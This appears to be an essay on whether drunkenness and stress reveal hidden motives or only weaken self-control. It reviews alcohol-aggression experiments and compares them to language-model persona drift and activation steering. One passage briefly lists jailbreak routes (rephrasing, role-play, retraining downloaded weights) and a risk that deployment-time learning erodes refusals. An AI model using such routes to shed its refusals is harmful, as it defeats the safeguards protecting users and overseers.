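# Whether Stress, Intoxication and Fatigue Reveal True Motives or Degrade Self-Control

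## The question and the terms it needs

Many people believe that drink, exhaustion and danger show what a person is really like. The saying *in vino veritas*, "in wine there is truth", is traditionally credited to the Roman writer Pliny the Elder, and Live Science's *Are people more honest when they're drunk?* traces similar sayings back to ancient Greece. Psychologists have tested the idea with alcohol, tiring tasks and laboratory stress. People now reason similarly about language models. When a chatbot turns hostile late in a long conversation, some users conclude that the hostility was there all along, hidden by politeness.

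A usually polite colleague has six drinks at a party and insults an old friend. He may have wanted to say it for years and held it back (the revelation view). He may have had no such wish, and reacted to a teasing remark without noticing the reasons to let it pass (the narrowing view, called alcohol myopia when the cause is alcohol). He may have learned that drunk people say outrageous things and are forgiven, and behaved accordingly (the script view). Or he may be polite when sober and rude after six drinks, with neither version more real than the other (the conditional view). All four accounts fit the insult, so it gives the friend little basis for deciding whether to keep trusting him.

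### Motive, disposition and restraint

A *motive* is a wish or aim that moves someone to act, such as a wish to humiliate the friend. A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Philosophers usually specify a disposition by what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls its stimulus conditions and its characteristic manifestation. Sugar, for example, is soluble, which means that it dissolves when put in water. A dry sugar cube in the cupboard is still soluble, and a person can likewise have a disposition for years without showing it.

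The insult is decent evidence of a disposition and much weaker evidence of a motive. It shows that the colleague can insult a friend after six drinks, or perhaps only when it is also late, the friend has just teased him and other people are laughing. Nobody at the table knows which of those conditions mattered. Everyday character words such as "aggressive" omit these conditions, just as "fragile" doesn't specify what has to happen before the thing breaks. Philosophers dispute whether we can always identify the conditions behind such words. Someone who calls the colleague "an aggressive man underneath" is describing a tendency that appeared under one set of conditions without including those conditions in the description.

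*Restraint* is whatever ordinarily keeps a person from doing what the moment prompts them to do. An *altered state* is any condition, such as drunkenness, fatigue or stress, in which a person behaves differently from usual. This definition deliberately leaves open why the behavior changes, because that is in dispute.

### Lost restraint and revealed motive

Someone who says "the drink brought it out of him" is making two claims. The first is that his restraint had weakened, and the second is that he then showed his real motive, something he already wanted before he drank. His restraint can weaken without revealing any such motive.

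Aaron White, a scientist at the US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, told Live Science that alcohol makes people more likely to say whatever is on their minds. This is a claim about restraint. What is on someone's mind may include a long-held opinion of a friend, but also half-formed jokes, brief irritation at an interruption, and ideas the person would disown a second later. Sober people leave most of this unsaid. If alcohol leads someone to say more of it, listeners still have to work out which parts the speaker meant.

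Most of the research literature also concerns restraint. *Why do people behave immorally when drunk?* (2015), a paper in moral philosophy, reports that most contemporary work on the psychological effects of alcohol uses variants of a "disinhibition" theory. Such a theory does not by itself support *in vino veritas*, because it can be right that alcohol weakens restraint and still leave open what motivated the behavior.

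The psychologists Jacob Hirsh, Adam Galinsky and Chen-Bo Zhong argue, in a paper that the Kellogg School (2011) summarized, that drunkenness, power and anonymity all break down inhibitions, and that a person without inhibitions gives the most prominent response in the situation whatever its consequences. The same person may therefore act heroically in one setting and selfishly in another. If so, seeing that someone has lost restraint does not tell an observer how they will act, let alone which motive is the real one. A defender of the revelation view could fairly reply that perhaps the person had both generous and selfish motives all along, and the setting determined which one they acted on. That may be right, but it is an additional claim that needs its own evidence, such as signs of the motive from when the person was sober.

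The reverse is also possible. If the colleague had planned the insult for a week and drunk first to have an excuse, the insult would have expressed a real motive, and lost restraint would have had little to do with it.

People use "real" both for what is inside a person and for what is deepest in them. *The True Self*, a review of psychological research by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, found that people accept that a bad motive is internal to someone but are reluctant to count it as part of who the person is deep down. In one study it describes, participants attributed a man's change to his true self when he became a loving father, but to a surface self when he became a deadbeat father. People's own values also affect their judgments, as liberals tended to place homosexual urges in the true self, while conservatives did not. Knobe had argued in an earlier newspaper essay, quoted in Butterflies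 and Wheels' *When a person's true self comes out*, that the ordinary idea of a true self seems to contain a judgment about which lives are worth living.

This may help explain why the colleague's friends can say both "now we know what he really thinks" and "that wasn't him, it was the drink" about the same insult, sometimes in the same conversation. Evidence can address whether a motive existed before the altered state began and whether it helped produce the act. In what follows, "real motive" means only a motive that meets both conditions. No experiment with alcohol can settle which of his traits are the worthy ones.

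### Reading the experiments

The simplest experiment gives alcohol to some people and not to others, then compares them. Its weakness is that the drinkers also know they have been drinking. In *An Experimental Investigation of Drunk Personality Using Self and Observer Reports*, 156 people came to a laboratory in groups of friends, and half of them received alcohol. Participants and trained raters both judged the participants' personalities, and their judgments differed. According to ZME Science, the researchers could not rule out that drinkers had seen the changes in themselves that they expected to see.

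A *placebo condition* deals with this problem by giving some participants a drink that they believe is alcoholic but that contains little or no alcohol. If they become ruder than people who knowingly drink tonic water, the cause is their *expectancy*, their belief about what the drink will do to them. If people who drink real alcohol become ruder still, the additional rudeness is evidence of the drug's own effect. The method works best at low doses, because after six drinks few people are still fooled about whether they have been drinking alcohol.

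Researchers then need to say how big a difference is, in a unit that works across studies with different questionnaires and tasks. The usual *effect size*, written *d* or SMD (standardized mean difference), is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

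Men's heights within one country, for example, have a standard deviation of roughly 7 centimeters, so about two thirds of men are within 7 centimeters of the average. If the men of one town are on average 3.5 centimeters taller than the men of another, *d* is 3.5 / 7, or 0.5. A man picked at random from the taller town will then be taller than a man picked at random from the other about 64 times in 100. With a *d* of 0.2, a gap of 1.4 centimeters, this falls to 56 times in 100, hardly better than a coin toss. With a *d* of 0.8, it rises to 71.

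So even if alcohol raised rudeness by half a standard deviation, a respectable effect in psychology, many drinkers would be no ruder than many sober people. An average like this is much weaker evidence about one colleague on one evening than about the effect of alcohol in general.

Small studies measure *d* imprecisely. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.6 in either direction, so an estimate of 0.6 is compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one. A *meta-analysis* combines the effect sizes of many studies to get a more precise estimate, normally giving more weight to the larger ones, but it can include only the studies that researchers find. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that extreme less than one time in twenty. With 20 people per group, a study has to find a *d* of about 0.64 to reach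 significance. If journals publish only the significant results, every published effect from studies of this size will be large, even if the true effect is zero, and a meta-analysis of those studies will produce a large estimate with a narrow margin of error.

*Preregistration* is one defense against researchers picking whichever analysis happens to work. Before collecting data, they file a public plan that states their prediction, sample size and analysis. *The Drunk Utilitarian Revisited* reports a preregistered experiment on an earlier finding that drunk people are more willing to accept harm to someone for the greater good. This finding is odd because, on one theory, people need restraint to override their emotional recoil from causing such harm. Alcohol supposedly weakens restraint, so drinkers should accept less harm. However this puzzle is resolved, restraint can hold back humane reactions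 as well as ugly ones.

In a *preregistered multi-laboratory replication*, many laboratories repeat one study from the same plan and publish all the results together, including the failures. Twenty laboratories with 100 participants each would have 1,000 people per group, and the margin of error would shrink to about 0.09 if the laboratories differ only by chance. When such a replication and a meta-analysis of older, smaller studies give different results, the replication is usually more trustworthy.

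### What can change in a language model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its *weights*, together with a procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, developers have the model predict the next bit of text in a huge body of books, articles, code and forum discussions, and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Much of that text is about people, so predicting it well requires some representation of what people want and believe. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A model fresh from pretraining ended the story with David writing her a lukewarm reference.

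*Post-training* then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers use dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the weights so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. The model also learns to *refuse* some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A *jailbreak* is any input or alteration that makes a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks range from rephrasing a question or setting up a role-playing game to retraining the model, which anyone who has downloaded its weights can do.

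A *persona* is a character whose traits shape a model's replies, and a chatbot's default persona is the Assistant. Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as something like a character in a story that the model generates. They think it is sensible to speak of the character's goals and values, but riskier to speak that way about the network that produces it. So "disposition" is a safer word than "motive" for a model, because it doesn't imply an inner wish.

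Before producing each new piece of text, the model processes its *context*: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far (including the model's replies), and any documents someone has added. Contexts can be very long. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about 25 novels' worth of text, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

A model's weights do not change during a conversation. Developers freeze them before release, so telling a chatbot that it did well has no effect on them, as Transformer points out. When Anthropic's model Claude appears to remember a user from last month, it is using notes from a separate database, which are added to its context like any other text. The comparison with people is weakest here, because alcohol acts on the brain itself, while a long or threatening conversation acts on a model only through the text in its context. If a model is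 polite in its first reply and abusive in its eightieth, and nobody has altered the system in between, the cause is the accumulated text, plus some randomness in how the model picks its words.

One experimental exception is Google's Titans design, which attaches a small memory module that updates its own weights as it runs, while the main model stays frozen. If such designs spread, the comparison with people will get closer, and there will be a new danger. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* warns that a model that kept learning could lose its refusals, because they are stored in the same weights that further learning would alter.

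While the weights stay fixed, the numbers that each layer of the network computes, called *activations*, vary with every input. Researchers can look in the activations for a *direction*, a pattern that grows stronger as some trait of the output does. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this for personas in three models with downloadable weights. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, asked it the same 240 questions in each role, and averaged the activations over the answers that stayed in character. They also averaged the activations over answers the model gave as its ordinary self. Subtracting the role average from the ordinary average gave a direction that they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it indicates how far the model is from its default persona, so researchers can use it to track *persona drift*, a gradual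 move away from the assigned or default persona during a conversation.

*Steering* means adding such a direction to the activations, or removing it, while the model runs, and watching how the behavior changes. If *h* stands for the activations at some layer and *v* for the direction, the steered model continues from *h* + *αv*, where the experimenter chooses the strength *α*. An unsteered model told to act as a lawyer will typically still say that it is a language model and can offer legal assistance. When Lu and colleagues steered models a little way from the Assistant, the models became more likely to take on the role completely and stop identifying as an AI. With stronger steering, they often spoke in a mystical, theatrical style, whatever role they had been given.

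*An Introduction to Character Training*, an RLHF Book lecture on how developers shape a model's personality, places steering between prompting and training in strength and effort. Prompting changes only the context and is easier but less stable than steering. Training changes the weights, and its effects carry over into every later conversation. Steering does not change the weights, and its direct effect on the activations ends when the experimenter stops adding the vector.

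## The case that lost restraint reveals real motives

In the first book of *Laws*, the Greek philosopher Plato has an unnamed Athenian propose drinking as a way for a city to learn its citizens' characters. This goes further than the proverb *in vino veritas*, which can mean only that drinkers let secrets slip. The Athenian says that doing business with a man could reveal his savage temper, and trusting him with one's family could reveal his lust, but either test might do harm. He would rather watch the man drink, and calls wine a fair test of character, "safer, cheaper, and speedier than any other".

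Plato's Athenian compares wine to an imaginary potion that makes people more frightened with every drink, until even the bravest are terrified, and wears off after a night's sleep. Any lawgiver would want such a potion as a test of courage. None exists, but wine has the opposite effect. It makes drinkers so confident that they will say or do anything, so it can test whether their sense of shame holds. The drinking was also meant as training, since Plato thought that people learn to resist shamelessness by practicing among temptations, much as they learn courage by facing fears. His test therefore measured how well restraint survives as well as what it had been holding back, though people who quote the proverb today usually mean only the latter.

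### Impulse minus restraint

The modern version of the revelation view treats behavior as impulse minus restraint. On this view, alcohol lowers restraint, so whatever a drunk person does must already have been there as an impulse. This fits Aaron White's account, reported by Live Science, that alcohol dampens signals in the prefrontal cortex, which helps control impulses, and in the amygdala, which produces warning signals that can keep a sober person from making a social blunder.

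Hofmann, Friese and Strack (2009), in *Impulse and Self-Control From a Dual-Systems Perspective*, extend the model by describing two systems that guide behavior. In their account, the impulsive system relies on learned associations. Someone who has often enjoyed chocolate, for example, links the sight of it with pleasure and with reaching for it. The slower reflective system compares the urge with the person's standards, such as a diet, which takes attention and working memory. Each system activates a plan of action, and the more strongly activated plan alone determines what the person does. Alcohol, fatigue and distraction weaken the reflective system while the impulsive one keeps working.

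Suppose the polite colleague who insults his friend has an impulse to insult of 6 and restraint of 8, on an invented scale. He stays polite while sober, but if six drinks halve his restraint to 4, the insult comes out. Another guest has the same restraint but an impulse of only 2. After the same drinks she remains pleasant, because her restraint of 4 still exceeds her impulse. The view is at its most persuasive here, since it explains why the same drinks make one guest nasty and not another by a difference between them that existed before they drank.

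But a third guest may have an impulse of 6, the same as the colleague's, and restraint of 14. Drink halves his restraint to 7, which still exceeds his impulse, so he says nothing. He and the colleague differ only in restraint, so the insult doesn't show that the colleague bears more malice. Alcohol might also change the impulse. If it raised the second guest's impulse from 2 to 5 while halving her restraint, she would deliver the same insult out of a hostility that she mostly did not have when she arrived. The model supports the revelation view only if drink leaves impulses unchanged, and Plato's own description counts against that, because his drinker fills up with high hopes and a sense of power.

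### Who becomes aggressive when drunk

Most people who drink do not become aggressive. *Individual Differences in Alcohol-Induced Aggression*, a paper on research with primates, cites work in which alcohol made some individuals more aggressive and others less so. The best evidence for the revelation view comes from studies that use traits measured while people were sober to predict who will change when they drink.

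*One trait has huge impact on whether alcohol makes you aggressive* (PsyPost, 2011) describes one of the larger experiments on alcohol and aggression, run by Brad Bushman, Peter Giancola and their colleagues. The researchers asked 495 social drinkers how much they think about the future consequences of their actions. Half then drank alcohol in orange juice and reached an average blood alcohol level of 0.095 percent, above the usual American driving limit of 0.08. The other half drank juice with a trace of alcohol, from glasses whose rims the experimenters had sprayed with alcohol so that the drink would seem alcoholic. Everyone then played a reaction-time game of 34 rounds in which the winner of each round gave the loser an electric shock and chose its strength and length. There was no real opponent. The experimenters fixed the results so that each participant won half the rounds, and made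 the supposed opponent's shocks steadily worse. Drunk participants who paid little attention to the future gave the longest and strongest shocks. Alcohol made little difference to the shocks given by participants who thought ahead.

A drinker's sober personality therefore helps to predict their drunken behavior, as the revelation view requires. But thinking about consequences is a form of restraint, so the result doesn't imply that the heavy shockers wanted to hurt their opponent more than the others did. They may have had an equal wish to retaliate but less restraint, in which case they were like the colleague and the others were like the third guest.

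An experiment with 164 men comes closer to the model because its researchers measured anger and control of it separately. The men drank either a placebo or one gram of alcohol per kilogram of body weight, which is nearly six standard American drinks for a man of 80 kilograms. According to Innovations Report's *Why men with high levels of anger and low anger control should not drink alcohol*, the men most at risk were those with a hot temper and poor control over it. Something like impulse does contribute here, but a tendency to get angry is very different from a grudge against a particular friend.

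*Antisocial Personality Disorder, Alcohol, and Aggression* studied people with and without the disorder, which involves persistent disregard for others. On each of four days, they drank a different amount of alcohol and then did a task in which they could take points from an opponent. Alcohol increased aggression more in those with the disorder, and the increase was larger in people who had committed more aggressive acts in the past. The paper concludes that people who are more likely to be aggressive when sober, for whatever reason, are more likely to become more aggressive when they drink. The finding probably applies outside the laboratory to some extent. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's review *Alcohol* notes that the shocks people choose to give in similar games correlate with the physical assaults they report.

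This is good evidence that drunken aggression draws on tendencies that people already had, but much poorer evidence that drink exposes hidden ones. The participants whom alcohol affected most had a record of aggression, so anyone who knew the record could have guessed the result beforehand. The proverb is most interesting when a gentle person turns out to be cruel, but none of these studies examines such a case.

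### What happens to self-control

If alcohol removes restraint, differences in restraint should matter less among drunk people than among sober ones. Meldrum, Mindthoff and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evidence that alcohol intoxication diminishes the inhibitory effect of self-control*, tested this with reactive aggression, meaning aggression in response to a provocation. They compared sober, intoxicated and placebo groups on two measures based on short written scenarios. Among sober participants, those with more self-control were less aggressive. Among intoxicated participants, they found no statistically significant link. In the scenario with the clearer result, the link stopped being statistically significant at a breath alcohol level equivalent to about one drink.

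That looks as if alcohol removed the effect of restraint, but the link was also not significantly different from zero in the placebo group. If believing that one has had a drink is enough to remove the benefit of self-control, alcohol's action on the brain cannot be the whole explanation. A link can also lose statistical significance without disappearing, and the journal has published a correction to the paper. Other researchers disagree about the role of belief. *Harmful Alcohol Use* cites placebo experiments in which people became aggressive merely because they thought they had been drinking, whereas according to HFG's review, alcohol itself causes the aggression, and only in some people.

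The result is also hard to reconcile with Bushman's. In his experiment, alcohol widened the gap between people who think ahead and people who don't. In the experiment by Meldrum and colleagues, it closed the gap between people with high and low self-control. *Self-Control, Intoxication and Violence*, a survey study of English and Swedish adolescents, agrees with Bushman's result. It found that frequent drunkenness was more strongly associated with violence among those with poor self-control, though frequent drinkers may also differ from their peers in other ways. The model could produce both patterns, since a partial loss of restraint would leave the most restrained people calm and a total loss would make everyone alike. But then the gap should close at high doses, whereas it closed after about one drink in Meldrum's experiment and stayed open above the driving limit in Bushman's. Perhaps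 the results differ because one experiment asked people to imagine a provocation and the other gave them shocks. Until someone runs both tasks on the same drinkers, Meldrum's experiment is weak support for the claim that alcohol removes restraint. It also can't show whether the motives left behind are real, because it didn't measure motives.

Hofmann and colleagues argue that finding more aggression or eating in a drunk group is only indirect evidence that impulse has taken over. They recommend measuring each person's impulse beforehand and checking whether it predicts behavior better after drinking. In a study they describe, women answered questions about how strictly they controlled their eating. They also took a version of the Implicit Association Test, which estimated their automatic liking for candy from how quickly they sorted pictures of it together with pleasant or unpleasant words.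 They then drank orange juice, with or without vodka, and tasted candy. Of the two measures, only dietary standards predicted how much the sober women ate, and only automatic liking predicted how much the drinkers ate.

This is the pattern the revelation view requires, because a liking for candy that existed before the drink helped lead people to eat it. The comparison drink was plain juice, not a placebo, so participants' expectations about alcohol may explain part of the result. Candy is also an easy case, since few people are unsure whether they like it.

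### Predictions that could fail

The revelation view is a stronger claim than that drunk people behave differently, so it should rule out some patterns of behavior. If the colleague has a standing wish to humiliate his friend, drink should push him in the same direction in June and in September, provided the settings are similar. Experiments that compare one group of drinkers with another on a single day cannot show this. The study of antisocial personality did test people repeatedly, but always with a task that invited hostility. A proper test would also give the same drinkers chances to be kind. If someone was cruel one evening and kind the next, a defender could again reply that both motives had been there all along, but a view that fits any result would not help the friend decide whom to trust.

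If drink, tiredness and stress all work by removing restraint, they should also uncover the same impulses in the same person. Experiments by Hofmann and colleagues offer some support. Automatic liking predicted how much candy people ate after a task meant to cause *ego depletion*, a proposed drop in self-control after earlier use of it, which later researchers have had trouble replicating. It also predicted whether people chose chocolate or fruit while remembering an eight-digit number, but not while remembering a single digit, and it predicted chocolate eating in people who had just been thinking about their own death. These were separate experiments, however, so they show that several impairments have similar average effects, but not whether the people who give in to chocolate when drunk are the same ones who give in when tired.

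The third requirement is that what a person says or does in the altered state matches an independent sign of the motive from before. This prediction has the best support, from the candy study and the records of past aggression. It is also the easiest for an ordinary observer to apply. The friend could ask whether the colleague had complained about him to other people or had been cold to him for months.

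### Whether restraint is part of the self

Even if all of these predictions held, it wouldn't follow that the colleague's impulse is more truly his than the restraint that usually governs it. In a 1971 paper on freedom of the will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who craves a drug but also wants the craving not to move him. When he takes the drug, he acts on one of his own desires, but not on the one he sides with. Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), separated what people want from what they value. His example is a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racket but sees nothing good in doing it. If a few drinks had led the player to strike, onlookers would have learned that he had a real urge, but they would have been wrong to think he was pretending when he walked off the court on other days.

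A motive is real, as defined here, if it existed before the act and helped to produce it. The colleague's wish to spare his friend's feelings meets that definition every evening he holds his tongue, so his sober politeness reveals as much about his motives as his drunken insult does.

Defenders of the revelation view can answer that this depends on why he held back. Some people restrain themselves out of affection, others because they are afraid of losing a job. If fear of the consequences was all that kept the colleague polite, removing the fear does show how he would treat his friend with nothing to lose. Defenders can also answer that the principles people endorse don't always represent them best. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but cannot bring himself to do it. Most readers think better of the sympathy he regards as his weakness than of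 his principles. Both replies seem right to me, but they require knowing what kind of restraint a person had, and the drunken episode doesn't show that.

Unlike either philosopher, people ordinarily assign to the true self whichever urge or principle they approve of. Two of the experiments by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) on this point held up when Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated them in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, a preregistered study of 803 Americans. Both results are given as partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation in people's answers associated with the tested difference after setting aside other factors. For the preference for good changes over bad ones, it fell from 0.39 in the original to 0.20 in the replication, which is still large. For the influence of the observers' own political morality, it rose from 0.04 to 0.35.

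The same bias affects judgments about giving in to temptation. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) report in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* that whether people see weakness of will in someone's behavior depends on whether they approve of the behavior.

A friend's feeling that the insult showed "the real him" is poor evidence, because it may depend on what the friend already thinks of the colleague. A defender of the revealed-motives view can accept this and reply that the colleague either had a grudge before the party or didn't, however biased the observers are. This is sensible, but it narrows the claim from what the colleague is really like to whether he had one grudge, and that needs evidence from before he started drinking.

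## The case that drink narrows attention to the most prominent cues

In 1990 the psychologists Claude Steele and Robert Josephs proposed that drinkers respond to whatever is most obvious at the moment and largely miss everything else. They called this *alcohol myopia*, after the medical term for nearsightedness. Their explanation of drunken behavior doesn't require a hidden grudge. On their account, if something friendly had been more obvious to the polite colleague than his friend's teasing remark, drink should have made him gentler than he is when sober, which the revelation view gives no reason to expect.

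### How narrowed attention changes behavior

Alcohol reduces how much information a person can process at once. The drinker spends most of the remaining capacity on *salient* cues, the ones that stand out, so weaker or more distant cues lose their influence. These include future consequences and standards that a person has to call to mind. *Alcohol and Violence in the Emergency Room* quotes Steele and Josephs on the resulting state, *alcohol myopia*, in which "superficially understood, immediate aspects of experience" have a disproportionate influence on what people do and feel. Peter Giancola, a psychologist who ran several experiments on the theory, put it more simply in HealthDay's *Distraction can defuse drunken violence*, saying, "You can only pay attention to what's right in your face."

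A cue can stand out because it differs from its surroundings, as a red dot does among white ones, or because the person already has it in mind. *Alcohol myopia and goal commitment* gives the example of people judging themselves. Most people want to think well of themselves, so flattering facts come to mind first, and drinkers rely on those facts more heavily than sober people do.

In an argument, the provocation is usually more prominent than the reasons to stay calm. An insult is loud and immediate, while remembering that a friend has had a terrible month takes some effort. Narrowed attention will therefore often look exactly like lost restraint. The two accounts predict different behavior only when a reason for restraint becomes the most prominent cue.

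Suppose, again on an invented scale, that the teasing remark pushes the colleague toward an insult with a strength of 6, and that twenty years of friendship pull him away from it with a strength of 8. Sober, he takes both into account, so the balance is 6 − 8 = −2 and he stays polite. Suppose also that after six drinks the most prominent cue keeps its full strength and any other cue keeps only a quarter. If the remark is most prominent, the balance is 6 − 2 = 4, and he insults his friend. But if the friend makes the same remark during a toast to their twenty years together, the friendship is most prominent. The remark then counts for only 1.5, so the balance is 1.5 − 8 = −6.5, and he is further from an insult than he was when sober.

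The colleague feels the same about his friend in both versions of the party. If drink's only effect were to halve his restraint, as in the model of impulse minus restraint, the balance would be 6 − 4 = 2, and he would deliver the insult with or without the toast.

### Inhibitory conflict

Alcohol should matter most in an *inhibitory conflict*, a situation that strongly prompts an act and also gives strong reasons against it. If the colleague had almost no reason to hold back, say a strength of 1 instead of 8, the balance would be 5 when he was sober and 5.75 when he was drunk, so he would insult his friend either way.

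Steele and Southwick (1985), in *Alcohol and social behavior I*, tested this prediction on 34 existing studies covering 12 kinds of social behavior. They rated each test of alcohol's effect as high or low in inhibitory conflict and checked their ratings against those of independent judges. Drinkers behaved 0.1 standard deviations more extremely than sober people in low-conflict tests and one standard deviation more extremely in high-conflict tests. A randomly chosen drinker would therefore behave more extremely than a randomly chosen sober person about 53 times in 100 under low conflict and 76 times in 100 under high conflict. The influence of conflict grew with the dose, and people's expectations about alcohol did not account for it.

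A gap that wide is hard to dismiss, although the meta-analysis drew on published studies from before preregistration. The bigger problem is that the revelation view predicts the same gap, because if drink removes restraint, it will change little where there was no restraint to remove. In 1985 Steele and Southwick described damage to the processes that inhibit a response, which is closer to lost restraint than the theory Steele and Josephs published five years later.

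Interviews with drinkers suggest that conflict matters outside the laboratory too. For *Why Some but Not Others?*, Gleason, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 men who have sex with men, all of whom drank and often had casual sex. Eleven thought that alcohol made them take more sexual risks. These men generally worried about infections, especially from new partners. The other 15 reported no effect, mostly because they saw little risk and would have done the same things sober. One 24-year-old cared less about condoms with partners he knew. With a stranger, he might decide that he should wear one, or he might be "too buzzed, just screw it." Inhibitory conflict would produce this pattern, but the evidence is what the men believed about their own drinking, and Gleason and colleagues designed the interviews with this theory in mind.

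Most research on drunken excess concerns things people regret, but people can also feel inhibitory conflict about a good deed. In a companion paper to the 1985 meta-analysis, Steele, Barbara Critchlow and Thomas Liu asked participants to help an experimenter by doing more of a tedious task. Drinkers helped more than sober participants when there was both strong pressure to agree and a strong wish to refuse. A plea for help from someone in the room is harder to ignore than the boredom to come. If drink mainly uncovered selfish impulses, the drinkers should have helped less.

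Later findings on helping are mixed. People usually help less readily when others are present, but *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* (2016) found that people who had been drinking helped faster when others were present. They may have noticed the person in need and paid less attention to the onlookers. But drinkers in bars choose how much to drink, and sociable people may both drink more and help more. PsyPost's *A moderate dose of beer reduces your willingness to help others* describes an experiment with the opposite result. After alcoholic beer, people with low-risk drinking habits became less willing to help others in pain, while heavier drinkers' willingness did not change. Supporters of alcohol myopia would have to show that the situation made the burden of helping more prominent than the pain. Without that, the experiment is evidence against a general rule that drink makes people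 respond to anyone in need.

### Changing what drinkers notice

To separate narrowed attention from lost restraint, researchers have to change which cue is prominent and keep the rest of the situation the same. MacDonald, Fong and colleagues (2000) did this in four studies in *Alcohol Myopia and Condom Use*, explicitly testing the two theories against each other. If alcohol simply disinhibits, drinkers should be more willing than sober people to have unprotected sex whatever the surroundings. Drinkers were more willing when the surroundings encouraged sex, but the two groups reported equally cautious intentions when there were subtle reminders of the risks. In the fourth study, drinkers were more cautious than sober people when the reminders were strong.

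According to Salon (2000), researchers working in bars stamped patrons' hands with "AIDS Kills," "Safe Sex" or a smiley face, gave them a breath test and asked them to read about a sexual encounter and report what they would do. Drunk patrons with a smiley face were more likely than sober people to intend to have unsafe sex, while those with the "AIDS Kills" stamp were half as likely as sober people to intend to have sex without a condom. The smiley-face results show that a stamp alone did not produce the caution.

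An ink stamp cannot restore working memory or judgment. If alcohol had removed these patrons' fear of disease, two words on the hand should not have made them more careful than people who had drunk nothing. The evidence is weaker because everyone answered questions about an imagined encounter. A person at the bar can intend to use a condom and then not use one at home, where the stamp may no longer be the most noticeable thing.

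Gambling experiments measured behavior rather than intentions. Wagner, Sevincer and colleagues (2018) gave participants alcohol or a placebo in three laboratory studies and showed some of them the low chances of winning in large letters. Drinkers who saw the large letters gave up sooner on a computerized slot machine than sober participants did, and they took smaller risks in a separate lottery game. Gambling seems to be a good example of an activity in which the discouraging facts are normally hard to see, since casinos display the prizes more prominently than the odds.

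Aggression researchers have more often tried to distract people from the provocation. Giancola and Corman (2007), in *Alcohol and Aggression*, had men play a shock game against a fictitious opponent, much like the one in Bushman's experiment. Some of the men also had to remember four items in the right order. This distraction made the men who had drunk alcohol so much less aggressive that they gave milder shocks than the placebo group. The same task did not calm sober men, according to *Alcohol Causes Aggression. Can It Reduce Aggression Too?*, psychologist Dominic Parrott's account for the International Society for Research on Aggression. If the drinkers were aggressive because alcohol had released their hostility, it is not obvious why remembering a short sequence would make them less aggressive.

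In a second study, Giancola and Corman varied how much the men had to remember. Lighter and heavier memory tasks did not reduce aggression, so the calming effect appeared at only one level of difficulty and is fragile. A light task plausibly leaves a drinker with enough attention for the opponent's shocks. The heavy task's failure is harder to explain. The men may have found it too difficult and stopped trying, but that guess would need its own test.

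Gallagher and Parrott (2011), in *A cognitive and behavioral test of the attention-allocation model*, repeated the experiment with 159 men and also measured their attention with a dot probe task. In this task, two words usually appear on a screen and a dot then replaces one of them. People react faster if the dot appears where they were looking, so their reaction times show which word had caught their attention. Distraction again reduced aggression in the drinkers. According to ISRA, distracted drunk men attended less to aggressive words, while undistracted drunk men tended to attend to them. This links the change in behavior to a change in attention, which was only an assumption in the 2007 experiment. The sober men knew they had drunk no alcohol, so beliefs about drinking could have contributed to the difference between drunk and sober men, though not to the difference between distracted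 and undistracted drinkers.

In an early test with 64 college men, the results were the reverse of the prediction. Drinkers who had been distracted from a provocation tended to be the most aggressive group, and undistracted drinkers the least aggressive. That test used a different kind of provocation and perhaps a less absorbing distraction, but it should lower confidence that distraction reliably calms drunk people.

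The largest effect comes from one of the smallest experiments. In *Alcohol, violence, and the Alcohol Myopia Model*, Giancola, Duke and Ritz (2011) gave alcohol to 16 men and had them play the shock game. Eight men saw cues that encouraged violence and eight saw cues that discouraged it. The groups were equally drunk, but the men who saw the discouraging cues were far less aggressive (*d* = 1.65). If that estimate is right, a random man from the violence-promoting group would be more aggressive than a random man from the other group about 88 times in 100. With only eight men per group, however, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.8. The experiment also had no sober group, so it shows that cues can influence drunk men, but not that they influence drunk men more than sober ones, which is the part of the theory that concerns alcohol.

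The condom and gambling studies are stronger evidence on this question because they compared drunk and sober people under the same cues and found that the drunk people could be more careful. The aggression experiments found that drinkers could also be less aggressive than sober people in a hostile situation, though mostly when something distracted them from the hostility.

### Whether attention itself narrows

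If alcohol narrows attention, the effect should also appear in tasks unrelated to sex, gambling or fighting, such as remembering an event. Drunk witnesses should remember the central details as well as sober ones do but forget more of the peripheral ones. *An experimental examination of the effects of alcohol consumption* cites one study that found this pattern and others in which drunk and sober people did not differ in how they remembered central and peripheral details. In those other studies, both drunk and sober people remembered the central details better.

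Reaction times give somewhat better support. In the 2023 study *Alcohol-induced deficits in reactive control of response selection and inhibition*, 35 men drank enough vodka to reach a breath alcohol level of about 0.11 percent. Alcohol slowed their correct responses more when parts of a display prompted conflicting responses than when they all prompted the same one. This resembles a small-scale inhibitory conflict. The men also compensated to some extent by preparing more in advance, which suggests that a drinker who expects a conflict can partly offset the impairment.

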